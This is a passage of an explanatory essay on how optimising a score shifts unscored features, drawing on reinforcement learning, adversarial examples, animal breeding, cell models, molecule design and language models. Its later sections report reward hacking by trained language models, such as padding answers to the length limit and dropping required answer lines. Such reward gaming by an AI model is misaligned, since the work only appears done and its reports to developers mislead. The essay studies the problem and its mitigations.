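The cube has about 10³⁰¹ corners, and the directed search finds the best one after scoring about a thousand options. This weakens the objection that a machine with 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. But the search works only because each coordinate adds to the score separately. If the effect of one coordinate depended on many others, changing them one at a time could lead to an option that scores far below the best but that no single change improves.

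Training a language model by reinforcement learning is also a directed search, because it adjusts the model in directions that raise its reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward depended on surface features of a model's answers to legal questions. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Answer lengths clustered at the maximum the program allowed. The search therefore drove length to a limit, but length affected the reward, so it wasn't an ignored dimension.

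### Why the true goal can gain and then lose

A search that stops short of the corner may serve its designers better than one that gets there. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the geometry of corners to explain why. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which action to take in each state of its environment. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads the program to take each action in each state, counting later steps for less:

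η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all steps t. The expected total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies:

J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

A policy's expected reward is the sum of R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. With finitely many states and actions, the possible lists of these frequencies form a polytope, a bounded set with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, and at least one corner is optimal. An optimal corner can be an ordinary policy, such as a car always turning left at a certain junction.

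The program maximises a proxy for the true reward, which is what its designers want. Each reward is a direction in the polytope. If the angle between them is zero, they rank all policies identically. If the angle is less than 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Once the path hits a side of the polytope and has to turn, the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise.

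Suppose a car's driving can vary in two ways, the directness of its route (x) and the harshness of its braking and acceleration (y). Both range from −1 to 1 and start at 0. The proxy is 2x + y, but the passengers want 2x − y, so the angle between the two goals is about 53°. The path that raises the proxy fastest increases x twice as quickly as y until x reaches its limit at x = 1, y = 0.5. By then the passengers' total has risen from 0 to 1.5. The route can't become any more direct, so only harsher driving can raise the proxy further. At the corner, where x and y are both 1, the proxy has risen from 2.5 to 3 and the passengers' total has fallen to 1.

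The passengers are still better off than at the start. If they wanted x − 1.5y instead, the angle would be about 83°, and their total would rise only to 0.25 before falling to −0.5.

The path can turn many times in a polytope with many sides. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. Later stretches therefore point further away from the proxy's direction, so the true reward is more likely to fall the longer the optimisation continues.

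*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case with only three corners, each a policy that always takes the same action. One action is useless. The second gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time, while the third is correct 10% of the time and always brief. The proxy weights correctness and brevity equally, so the third action scores 1.10 on average and the second 1.01. The true reward gives correctness 90% of the weight, so the second action is worth 0.83 and the third 0.19.

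The starting policy takes the useless action half the time, the second action 45% of the time and the third 5%. Training first replaces the useless action mostly with the second, which is already common. Then the third action gradually replaces the second because of its small advantage. The true reward starts at 0.38, rises, then falls to 0.19.

### How often the fall occurred

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, including grids to cross, cliffs to avoid and randomly connected networks of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They then trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure.

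The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how far the proxies were from the true reward, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. It also includes falls of any size, and small falls were much more common than large ones.

In these experiments, the size of the fall depended more on how well the proxy matched the true reward than on the number of dimensions. The angle between the two explained about 8% of the variation, with larger angles leading to larger falls. Adding states or actions adds dimensions to the polytope, but the number of states had no significant effect, and the number of actions had a detectable effect that explained less than 1% of the variation.

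Wahi describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, with an imperfect proxy, the true reward can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

### When to stop

If the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they can stop before a fall is possible. The rule is to stop before the first stretch of the path on which

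(proxy gained) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

Here ‖R₁‖ is the proxy gained per unit of distance when the path follows the proxy's direction. After a turn, the path makes an angle φ with that direction, and the gain per unit of distance drops to ‖R₁‖ · cos φ. The true reward's direction is at an angle θ to the proxy's. In the worst case it is on the opposite side from the path, so its angle with the path is φ + θ. The true reward then falls if φ + θ > 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ.

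For the car, sin θ is 0.8 and ‖R₁‖ is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second only 1, so the rule stops the car at the turn, where the passengers' total peaks at 1.5.

The rule is designed to avoid losses under every true reward within the angle, so it often stops too soon. If thrill-seeking passengers wanted x + 2y, their reward would be only 37° from the proxy. Their total would be 2 at the turn and 3 at the corner, so stopping at the turn would give them a third less than they could have had.

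In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost true reward, on average about 10% in the random environments and 44% in the cliff environments. That is a large loss, given that four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. Designers would also have to estimate θ, and if their estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. One alternative is to pause at the stopping point, learn more about the true reward, and continue with a better proxy.

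Marklund and colleagues prove that limited capabilities can help, but only in the sense that some proxy and some level of pressure improve on the starting value. Their proof doesn't give designers a way to find that level for the proxy they have.

Newer methods limit how far a policy can move in directions that don't help the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy people already consider acceptable and assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated in the situations that arise under this policy. It counts a new policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the reference. By that definition, the drop from 1.5 to 1 in the car example isn't reward hacking, but the drop to −0.5 is.

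Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a lower limit on the change in true reward:

change in true reward ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Here r is the correlation, g is the rise in the proxy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions of the new policy and those of the reference policy. Rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Raising the proxy by g requires a divergence of at least g², and any divergence beyond that does not raise the proxy.

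With r = 0.5 and g = 1, a policy with the smallest possible divergence gains at least 0.5. At a divergence of 1.33 the guaranteed gain is zero, and at 2 the policy could lose 0.37. The correlation covers only situations and actions that occur under the reference policy, so the limit applies only if the new policy stays within them, and a directed search may well go beyond them.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a related restriction in a preliminary study in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a small language model on maths problems that contained a loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. When they restricted changes to the model to directions learned from a short training run without the loophole,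 the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes.

Runs that exploited the loophole also changed direction more during training than clean runs. This resembles the turn at a side of the polytope, but Deng and colleagues measured the direction of changes to the model's weights, which lie in a different space. Their method needs some training data known to be free of loopholes.

### Large effects from small changes

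A directed search can also raise the score greatly without making any coordinate extreme. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this to explain why image classifiers misclassify images that someone has changed very slightly.

Suppose a linear score has n weights with an average size of m. If every coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

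ε · m · n

No coordinate has moved by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of coordinates. In the cube with 1,000 coordinates, raising each by 0.089 increases an average option's score as much as choosing the best of a million random options would. With a million coordinates, raising each by only 0.01, or half a percent of its range, adds 10,000 to the sum, which is 17 standard deviations. Fewer than one random option in 10⁶⁰ would score that far above average.

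Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are similar in size, random changes typically move the score by about ε · m · √n. For an image of 784 pixels, the directed change therefore moves the score about 28 times as far.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They changed the label it gave a photograph by shifting each value in the image by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. They also tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range. Those changes were visible, but a person could still read the digits.

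A neural network misclassified 89.4% of digits with directed changes. Training on such digits cut this error rate to 17.9%, but training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The random changes came from the same small region around each image as the directed ones, but were almost never as damaging.

Tanay and Griffin dispute that linearity explains these mistakes. They argue in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that some linear classifiers aren't sensitive to small changes, as the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports. This is consistent with the formula. If a score depends on only one of 1,000 coordinates, the average weight is a thousandth of that coordinate's weight, and the advantage of having many coordinates disappears.

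The size of the effect also depends on how correlated the coordinates are. If the cube's million coordinates were all copies of one another, the sums of ordinary options would vary so much that adding 10,000 to a sum would shift it by only 0.017 standard deviations. Like concentration of measure, the large effect depends on many separate sources of variation.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that damaging changes became easier to construct as the number of dimensions rose, across several sets of images and types of network. It leaves open whether the main cause is the combination of geometry and data distribution or the design of the networks.

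### Extreme on which feature?

After the small changes in the million-coordinate cube, each of the option's coordinates is about as ordinary as before, but their average has moved 17 standard deviations. Whether the option counts as extreme depends on whether someone has thought to name the average coordinate as a feature.

The same is true of the budget with 100 attributes. In the best of a million splits, each ignored attribute loses about 12% of its share, or 0.12 standard deviations. But the total for the 99 ignored attributes falls from 99% of the budget to 87%, which is 12 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of the total is about 1% of the budget. Someone checking the ignored attributes one at a time would probably miss this, even though a total that low almost never occurs by chance.

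## What happened to unscored traits in farm animals, cell models and designed molecules?

Livestock breeders have selected animals on a score for many generations, and researchers have recorded what happened to the unscored traits. Growth, milk yield and similar traits depend on many genes and are roughly normally distributed, so breeding is a good test of the normal model. Computer models of cells test the claims about linear optima, and programs that design molecules test the claims about directed search.

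### How far a neglected trait moves

In best-of-n selection, an unscored feature moves on average by its correlation with the score times the winner's score. Breeders use almost the same formula, but theirs also allows for parents passing on only part of their advantage. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) give it in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*:

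CR₂ = i · h₁ · h₂ · r · σ₂

CR₂ is the change in an unscored trait after one generation of selection on a scored one. The intensity i is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above average on the scored trait. Each h is the square root of a trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences. The genetic correlation r measures how closely the genetic parts of the two traits move together, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the unscored trait.

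Suppose breeders keep the fastest-growing 10% of chickens, which gives a selection intensity (i) of about 1.75. Growth has a heritability of about 40%. If an unscored trait has a heritability of 10% and a genetic correlation of 0.3 with growth, it moves by about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, while growth moves by 0.7. After 30 generations at that pace, growth has moved 21 standard deviations and the unscored trait 3.2.

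Farmers can't see the genetic correlation directly. Well-fed cows may both give more milk and conceive more easily, which hides a negative genetic correlation between the two traits. With the same heritabilities as above, a genetic correlation of −0.5 and an environmental one of 0.2 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.05. The traits would look unrelated in the herd, but selecting for one would still lower the other.

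### Why breeding goes past the best animal

The best of a million animals is only about 4.9 standard deviations above average, but breeders have gone much further. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that chickens representing the meat breeds of 1957 and 2005 weighed 0.90 kg and 4.20 kg at 56 days. If the standard deviation in 1957 was 15% of the average weight, a typical 2005 bird was 24 standard deviations above the 1957 average, so no realistic number of 1957 chickens would have included one that heavy.

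Sexual reproduction makes this possible by recombining genes. Suppose growth depends on 1,000 genes, and each animal has two copies of each. If half of all copies are a version that speeds growth, an average animal has 1,000 fast copies, with a standard deviation of 22. The best of a million animals has about 1,109, far below the possible maximum of 2,000.

Two good parents have different sets of fast copies, and some of their offspring inherit more than either parent had. Breeders keep these offspring and mate them with each other. With the intensity and heritability above, the average number of fast copies rises by about 25 per generation at first, so after five or six generations the average animal has more than the best of the original million. By then only about 56% of copies are fast, so plenty of variation is left. If breeders cloned the best animal instead, they would have to wait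 for new mutations to improve on it.

This can't continue forever. Rauw and colleagues note that several long mouse experiments reached a limit, and chickens raised for meat may be near theirs. These chickens now reach 2.2 kg in 34 or 35 days, and *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that growing at the apparent biological limit would shorten that by only 1.2 days.

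### What happened to the animals' health

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 references on the side effects of selecting farm animals for production. The table gives some of their clearest comparisons. In the unselected lines, breeders mated animals without choosing them for production.

| Selected animals | Unscored trait | Selected | Unselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial broilers of 1991, compared with a 1957 line | Deaths by 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% |
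| The same broilers | Abnormal cartilage in the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Turkeys selected for weight | Deaths in an outbreak of erysipelas | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Boars selected for lean growth | Weak rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Jersey cows selected for milk | Days from calving to conception | 110 | 99 |

The leg disorder became 40 times as common, but this may not have required a very large shift in the chickens' underlying tendency to develop it. If that tendency is normally distributed and the disorder develops above some threshold, an increase from 1.2% to 47.5% means the average tendency moved by about 2.2 standard deviations. The increase in deaths corresponds to a shift of only 0.7 standard deviations.

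The two lines in the broiler comparison didn't come from the same original population, so some of the difference in health could have existed before selection. But a link between growth and health is plausible, because muscle needs oxygen and the selected chickens had smaller hearts and lungs relative to their body weight. Most of the chickens that died after three weeks of age died suddenly or had leg problems or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that can follow heart failure. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes the circulation to fail.

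Rauw and colleagues explain many of the side effects by resource allocation. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and what it uses for growth or milk isn't available for fighting infection or coping with stress. This supply corresponds to the budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, except that selection can also enlarge it, for example by increasing appetite. Two traits that share the supply can then both rise.

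### The traits that didn't move

Many unscored traits changed little or not at all. The fast-growing broilers produced fewer antibodies in one test, but two other kinds of immune cell worked about as well as they did in the unselected line. In one pig experiment, two lines were selected in opposite directions for five generations. The selection differential (the difference between the chosen parents of the two lines) was about five standard deviations in daily weight gain, but the lines did not differ significantly in the soundness of their front legs.

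The results for dairy cows conflict. In one experiment, cows selected for milk took 217 days to conceive after calving and unselected cows took 74, but the comparison included only 20 cows. A study of 1,056 Jerseys found the 11-day difference in the table, and a study of 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in the trend over time. Another experiment found no significant difference in difficult births, retained placentas or udder swelling after 23 years of selection for milk. Some traits may even improve, as estimated genetic correlations suggest that high-yielding cows are slightly less prone to ovarian cysts.

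An unscored trait can also change in opposite directions under different scores. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* describes one study in which selection for body weight made young poultry less aggressive and another in which selection for egg production made hens more aggressive.

These results fit the correlated-response formula better than a general law that selection makes ignored traits extreme. Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects, so we can't infer from the length of their list how many of all possible traits changed. They expect there were desirable side effects too.

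The limit claim fits most health traits even less well. A broiler line with 9.7% mortality is far from the limit, at which every chicken would die. One reason is that survival was never completely unscored, since a chicken that dies young can't become a parent. Turkeys would normally have to mate to become parents, but male turkeys grew so heavy that they injured the hens. Breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination, which removed that requirement and allowed them to keep selecting for weight. Natural mating eventually became impossible, so in this case an unscored ability did fall to zero.

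### Adding the neglected traits to the score

Breeders can prevent some side effects by ranking animals on an index, a weighted sum of several traits. Suppose they know every cow's genetic values exactly, and milk and fertility have a genetic correlation of −0.3. They can hold fertility constant and still get 95% of the gain in milk they would get by selecting on milk alone. With a correlation of −0.6, they would get 80%. In practice they have to estimate the genetic values, so the results are less precise.

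Breeders partly reversed one side effect, body fat. Selecting mice for weight also makes them fat. In *Side Effects of Selection in Laboratory Animals*, Roberts suggests this is because a young mouse needs a large appetite to grow quickly, and the appetite doesn't shrink enough when lean tissue starts growing more slowly. Broilers also became fatter as they grew faster. Fat wastes feed, so breeders had a financial reason to reduce it. *Fighting Fat With Fat* reports that more refined selection has partly suppressed the tendency in commercial lines.

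Fertility in dairy cows has been harder to fix. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural information service, the problem became apparent around 2000, and breeders shifted their attention from milk towards health and reproduction. From about 2010, genetic testing made it easier to select for a balance of traits. But *Research in Reproduction*, published in 2017, found little improvement in fertility over the previous decade. Cows may have been slow to respond, or factors other than genes may have kept fertility low.

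Rauw and colleagues recommend a broader breeding goal and accept that production would then rise more slowly. They also note that changing a breeding programme may take five to ten years to affect commercial herds, so if breeders wait for a side effect to appear before changing the programme, it will persist in those herds for some time.

### Loops in models of a cell

A cell runs hundreds or thousands of chemical reactions at once. Biologists predict their rates, called fluxes, with flux balance analysis, which is a linear program:

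maximise c · v, subject to S · v = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u

Here v lists the fluxes. The matrix S records how much of each chemical every reaction makes or uses, so S · v = 0 means the cell uses each internal chemical as fast as it makes it. The weights c define the score, which is usually growth, and l and u are the lower and upper limits on the fluxes. Biologists can measure how fast a cell takes in nutrients, but often have no measured limit for an internal reaction, so they enter a large placeholder such as 1,000.

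Suppose a cell takes in 10 units of chemical A, turns it into B, and uses B to grow. The cell can also turn B into C and C back into A. If t units go round this loop, the fluxes are:

| Reaction | Flux |
|---|---|
| Taking in A | 10 |
| A to B | 10 + t |
| B to C | t |
| C to A | t |
| B to growth | 10 |

Growth is 10 whatever t is, and every chemical balances. If each internal flux can be at most 1,000, then t can be anything from 0 to 990. All these solutions are tied, as with the cabin temperature on the trip to the airport, and the simplex method will return either t = 0 or t = 990.

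A real cell can't run a loop like this, because each reaction needs a drop in energy, and energy can't drop at every step of a loop that ends where it began. *A proof for loop-law constraints in stoichiometric metabolic networks* compares this rule to Kirchhoff's second law, under which the voltages around a closed circuit add up to zero. The linear program has no variable for energy, so it allows the loop.

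Biologists often find loops with flux variability analysis, which holds growth at its maximum and then finds the lowest and highest possible values of each flux. In the example, the flux from B to C would range from 0 to 990, while the growth flux would be exactly 10. *Development of a Chlamydomonas reinhardtii metabolic network dynamic model* used this method on a model of a green alga and identified loops by the fluxes that reached 1,000 or −1,000.

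The method deliberately pushes each flux as far as it will go, so those values show what the score permits, not what an ordinary optimisation would return. Loops also cause problems in ordinary solutions. De Martino, Capuani and colleagues (2013), in *Counting and Correcting Thermodynamically Infeasible Flux Cycles in Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks*, developed a method for removing them and used it to correct the optimal solutions for 15 types of human cell.

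A simple fix is to choose the tied solution with the smallest total flux. In the example, the total is 30 + 3t, which is smallest when there is no loop. Counting the enzymes that each reaction needs against the cell's resources has a similar effect. Loopless methods instead add the missing physical constraint that every flux must run in a direction that some set of energies could drive. *Linear programming based gene expression model (LPM-GEM) predicts the carbon source* describes these methods as computationally intensive and offers a faster procedure that reduces the number of loops.

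In this case the algorithm explains the extreme values, since the score doesn't depend on t. The balance equations still determine the fluxes that supply growth, apart from any that are also part of a loop. The results don't support the excess claim either, because an unselected solution would usually have a large loop flux too. In a random draw from the example's whole feasible set, t would average about 500, since high growth and low growth allow almost the same range of loop fluxes. The limit of 1,000 is also only a placeholder, so the extreme fluxes that reach it in the model couldn't occur in the cell.

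### Long chains of carbon

Chemists measure how oily a compound is by its logP, the logarithm of how much of it dissolves in octanol (an oily alcohol) relative to water. Drug designers care about this because a drug usually has to pass through both water and fat. Programs that design molecules often use an estimate of logP as a test score, but it favours long carbon chains and large rings. Researchers therefore subtract two penalties:

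penalised logP = logP − SA − ring penalty

SA is a score for how hard the molecule is to make, and the ring penalty applies to rings of more than six atoms. *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) lists three versions of this calculation in common use, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

The penalties didn't solve the problem. *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced MolDQN, which builds molecules by reinforcement learning. Its molecules were "obviously not drug-like", partly because it could raise the score by "adding carbon atoms wherever possible". The score rose almost in proportion to the number of atoms. In *GraphDF* (2021), the four highest-scoring molecules were all long carbon chains that differed in a single atom.

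This is close to Dantzig's diet. The usual estimate of logP adds up a contribution from each atom, so each extra carbon raises the score by about as much as the last one, with no upper limit. Molecular size is a coupled dimension, because increasing it directly raises the score. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) lists a best score of 11.8 for MolDQN, which had a limit on length, and 45.0 for MARS, which had none. The programs differ in other ways too, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

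*Keeping it Simple* (2021) found that, before any search, the highest-scoring molecules in its training data tended to have very long carbon chains and few rings. Picking the best of those molecules would have shifted both traits in the same direction as the search did, though not as far.

The search method affected which kind of chain the programs produced. The highest-scoring solution known is a chain of sulfur atoms. In *Curiosity in exploring chemical space* (2020), all the programs got stuck on carbon chains until the researchers started them from a sulfur atom, after which some found the sulfur chain. A stronger search therefore replaced one odd molecule with another that scored higher. *Molecular Design in Synthetically Accessible Chemical Space via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found many halogen and phosphorus atoms in MolDQN's output, because those atoms add a lot to the estimated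 logP.

Optimising for a score called QED gives a different result. QED measures how well eight properties of a molecule match those of 771 approved oral drugs, so a molecule can't keep gaining by getting bigger. *Multi-view deep learning based molecule design and structural optimization* (2022) reports that its high-QED molecules had rings of five or six atoms, while its molecules with high penalised logP were long chains. The same optimiser produced both, so the difference came from the score. QED-optimised molecules could still be odd in ways that the eight properties don't cover.

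### Did the search cause the failures?

Most drug designers want a molecule that acts on a particular protein, and they often use a machine-learning model to predict whether a candidate will. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when a program optimises such a prediction.

The researchers split the data for each of three proteins in half. A model trained on the first half supplied the score. Two other models served as controls, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and one trained on the other half, since a molecule that really acts on the protein should get a high rating from all three.

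Three search programs raised the score, but the control ratings lagged behind and sometimes fell. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that many high-scoring molecules contained unstable or very uncommon groups of atoms. One of the programs also tended to produce heavy, oily molecules. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting quirks of the scoring model.

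Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned that conclusion. They held back a tenth of the original data, added close variants of those molecules, and compared the three models' ratings of the combined set. The models disagreed about the highest-scoring molecules even though no search had optimised them. For one protein, the third model gave less than 0.2 to molecules that the scoring model rated between 0.5 and 0.6.

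During the search, the control ratings never fell below the range that this original disagreement would predict. The gap could therefore result from ordinary selection on a score that correlates weakly with the control ratings. When Langevin and colleagues built tasks on which the models agreed better from the start, the failure didn't appear.

This is evidence against the excess claim in the case of the gap between the ratings, but it doesn't explain the strange groups of atoms. Langevin and colleagues accept that the search programs may still exploit quirks. The original datasets were also small, with at most 842 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones, so the models had little to learn from.

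### Do current generators still do this?

Designed molecules do become extreme on unscored traits when the score allows it. *TRACE* (Muthyala, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran two recent search methods on penalised logP, limiting every molecule to 60 non-hydrogen atoms and each run to 1,000 scored molecules. The winners averaged 59.2 atoms with one method and 59.8 with the other, so the limit determined their size. The method with the higher scores produced long oily chains and, in some runs, unusual phosphorus-rich structures.

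A similar problem appeared in crystal design. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), the reward included the crystal's predicted stability. The program learned to score well by generating crystals made of a single element, which weren't the better materials its designers wanted. They stopped this by penalizing every single-element crystal.

Muthyala and colleagues also give an example of repeated selection that resembles breeding. They tried to modify a catalyst, iron phthalocyanine, to hold its iron atom more tightly. Over eight rounds of ten candidates each, the energy needed to remove the iron rose from 0.42 to 2.59 electronvolts. On a scale where identical structures score 1, the typical candidate's similarity to the original catalyst fell from 0.59 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. The final winner's similarity to the previous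 round's best was 0.65. Many small steps had added up to a large change, but without a comparison run that made changes without selection, we can't tell how much of it was due to the score.

Broader tests of molecule generators also lack the pass rate of the same generator before optimisation. Pak (2026), in *HEDGEHOG*, checked the output of 22 generators for properties such as chemical plausibility and ease of synthesis. Out of 1,000 attempts, between 0 and 127 molecules passed, depending on the generator. In *The Dose Makes the Poison* (2026), 19.8% of the molecules from REINVENT4, a generator that uses reinforcement learning, passed a set of filters for drug-like properties. These figures show that many generated molecules are unsuitable as drugs, but without the earlier pass rates they can't show that optimising a score made the molecules worse.

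## What happens to unscored properties of language models' output?

Researchers can test a language model on the same questions before and after selection, a comparison that several of the molecule tests lacked. A text also has many properties that could change without anyone scoring them, such as its length, readability and the language it is in.

### The most probable text

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a token (a word or part of a word) from a list of probabilities, so every text has a probability, which can serve as a score. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation of a passage produced bland, often repetitive text. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) found that random samples from translation models matched the statistics of real translations well, while translations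 found by searching for high probability strayed from them.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an empty text and never gives any next word a probability above 50%. Any particular 20-word text then has a probability of at most about one in a million. The empty text is at least about a thousand times as probable, even though 99.9% of the model's texts aren't empty. The empty text is therefore atypical in the same way as the perfect run of 100 successes.

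A search for high-probability text directly favours short texts, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Length is therefore not one of the properties the score ignores.

### Length under best-of-n and under training

Developers more often score texts with a reward model. They can use it to pick the best of n responses, or they can train the language model to write responses that the reward model rates highly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, best-of-n selection and training by reinforcement learning with a constraint on KL divergence are equivalent in the limit.

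In practice, selecting the best of several responses and training a model to produce better ones can have very different effects on properties that nobody meant to change. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared the two on dialogue and summarisation, starting from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and using a reward model to judge quality. The best of eight responses should beat a single random response 8/9 of the time (89%), and selecting it hardly changed the average length. Two common training methods, DPO and IPO, nearly doubled the length at settings with similarly high win rates.

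When asked for a list of dirty words, a model trained with IPO refused in about 55 words, while a model trained with BoNBoN, a method designed to imitate best-of-n, refused in seven. Both models won about 85% of comparisons with the original model, so the extra length wasn't needed to reach that win rate.

DPO and IPO learn from pairs of responses, one better and one worse. They raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, but don't determine either probability. Suppose a model gives each response a probability of 1%. Training can make the better one five times as probable as the worse one by changing the probabilities to 1.67% and 0.33%, or to 0.5% and 0.1%. The second change frees 1.4 percentage points of probability for other texts, which may not resemble either response. When Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch trained a model this way on the best and worst of eight responses,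 the freed probability tended to go to very long texts.

This resembles the tied linear programs, where the algorithm decided whether the cabin temperature went to a limit. The reward model could still have had some influence. The best of eight responses scores 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on average, so if length had a correlation of 0.5 with the score, selection would have lengthened responses by 0.7 standard deviations. The small change in length suggests a weaker correlation among ordinary responses, but the reward model might still score longer responses higher among the much longer ones that training can reach.

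Response length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. The divergence is hard to estimate from a limited sample of texts, and a training method that relies on the estimate can exploit its errors. A developer who wants to keep length stable should also measure length.

### Is the property really unscored?

A score can depend on a property its designers didn't intend it to measure. If the people who rate responses tend to prefer long ones, a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to reward length. A rise in length would then be an effect of what the score rewards, so it would not be evidence that selection changes properties the score ignores.

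*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two cases. In the first, properties such as length and a deferential tone survive when a reward model compresses human judgement into one number, so training amplifies them. In the second, the score treats different behaviours as equal. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives the same mark to a valid proof and to a lucky guess with an invented argument.

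Only properties that don't affect the score can be used to test the claim about ignored dimensions. One way to identify them is to change one property, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. If a reward model rates a padded answer higher than the original, its score depends on length. Best-of-n doesn't protect against padding in that case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that picking the top-rated response can worsen the exploitation of a flawed reward model.

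A property can pass this test and still be coupled to the score. In *Better Call Reward*, the score rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length. The model was supposed to end each response with a yes-or-no line, which the score ignored. After training, the share of responses with a usable answer line had fallen from 90% to 10.9%, and the share of correct answers from 50% to 7.2%.

The model probably left out answers because each response was limited to 256 tokens. The score rewarded length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. Responses grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half, so many ended before the model reached the answer line. The token limit is like the budgets in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, with the answer line as the omitted attribute. The model might also have learned to avoid committing to an answer,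 and running it with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but it gave only about 35 answers.

### Tracking several qualities at once

If a single score doesn't show which quality is rising, a developer can keep the qualities separate during training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a preference model that compares responses on three dimensions, which roughly match helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

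For each prompt, the method compares eight responses on every dimension and rescales the results so that each dimension has the same spread. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 for verbosity scores and 0.5 for accuracy scores. A response one standard deviation above average in verbosity and one below average in accuracy would gain 2.5 points if the method added the raw scores, but it gains nothing when the scores are rescaled first.

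The method also tracks each dimension's share of the variation between responses. If the shares drift too far from their starting values, it gives less weight to the dimensions that have grown and strengthens the penalty on KL divergence. After one pass through the data, the model's win rates with and without this control differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. With the control, the win rate was 3.7 points higher after three passes and 8.7 points higher after five, because the runs without it got worse as training continued.

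The table compares five training methods, each applied to the same language model. GPRL is the new method. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo and are corrected for the judge's preference for long responses.

| Method | Source of the training signal | Corrected win rate | Average length relative to GPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs, no reward model | 40.3% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | Single rating | 41.9% | 1.18 |
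| SPPO | Three-dimensional preference model | 39.5% | 1.49 |
| GPO | Three-dimensional preference model | 39.0% | 2.03 |
| GPRL | Three-dimensional preference model | 56.5% | 1.00 |

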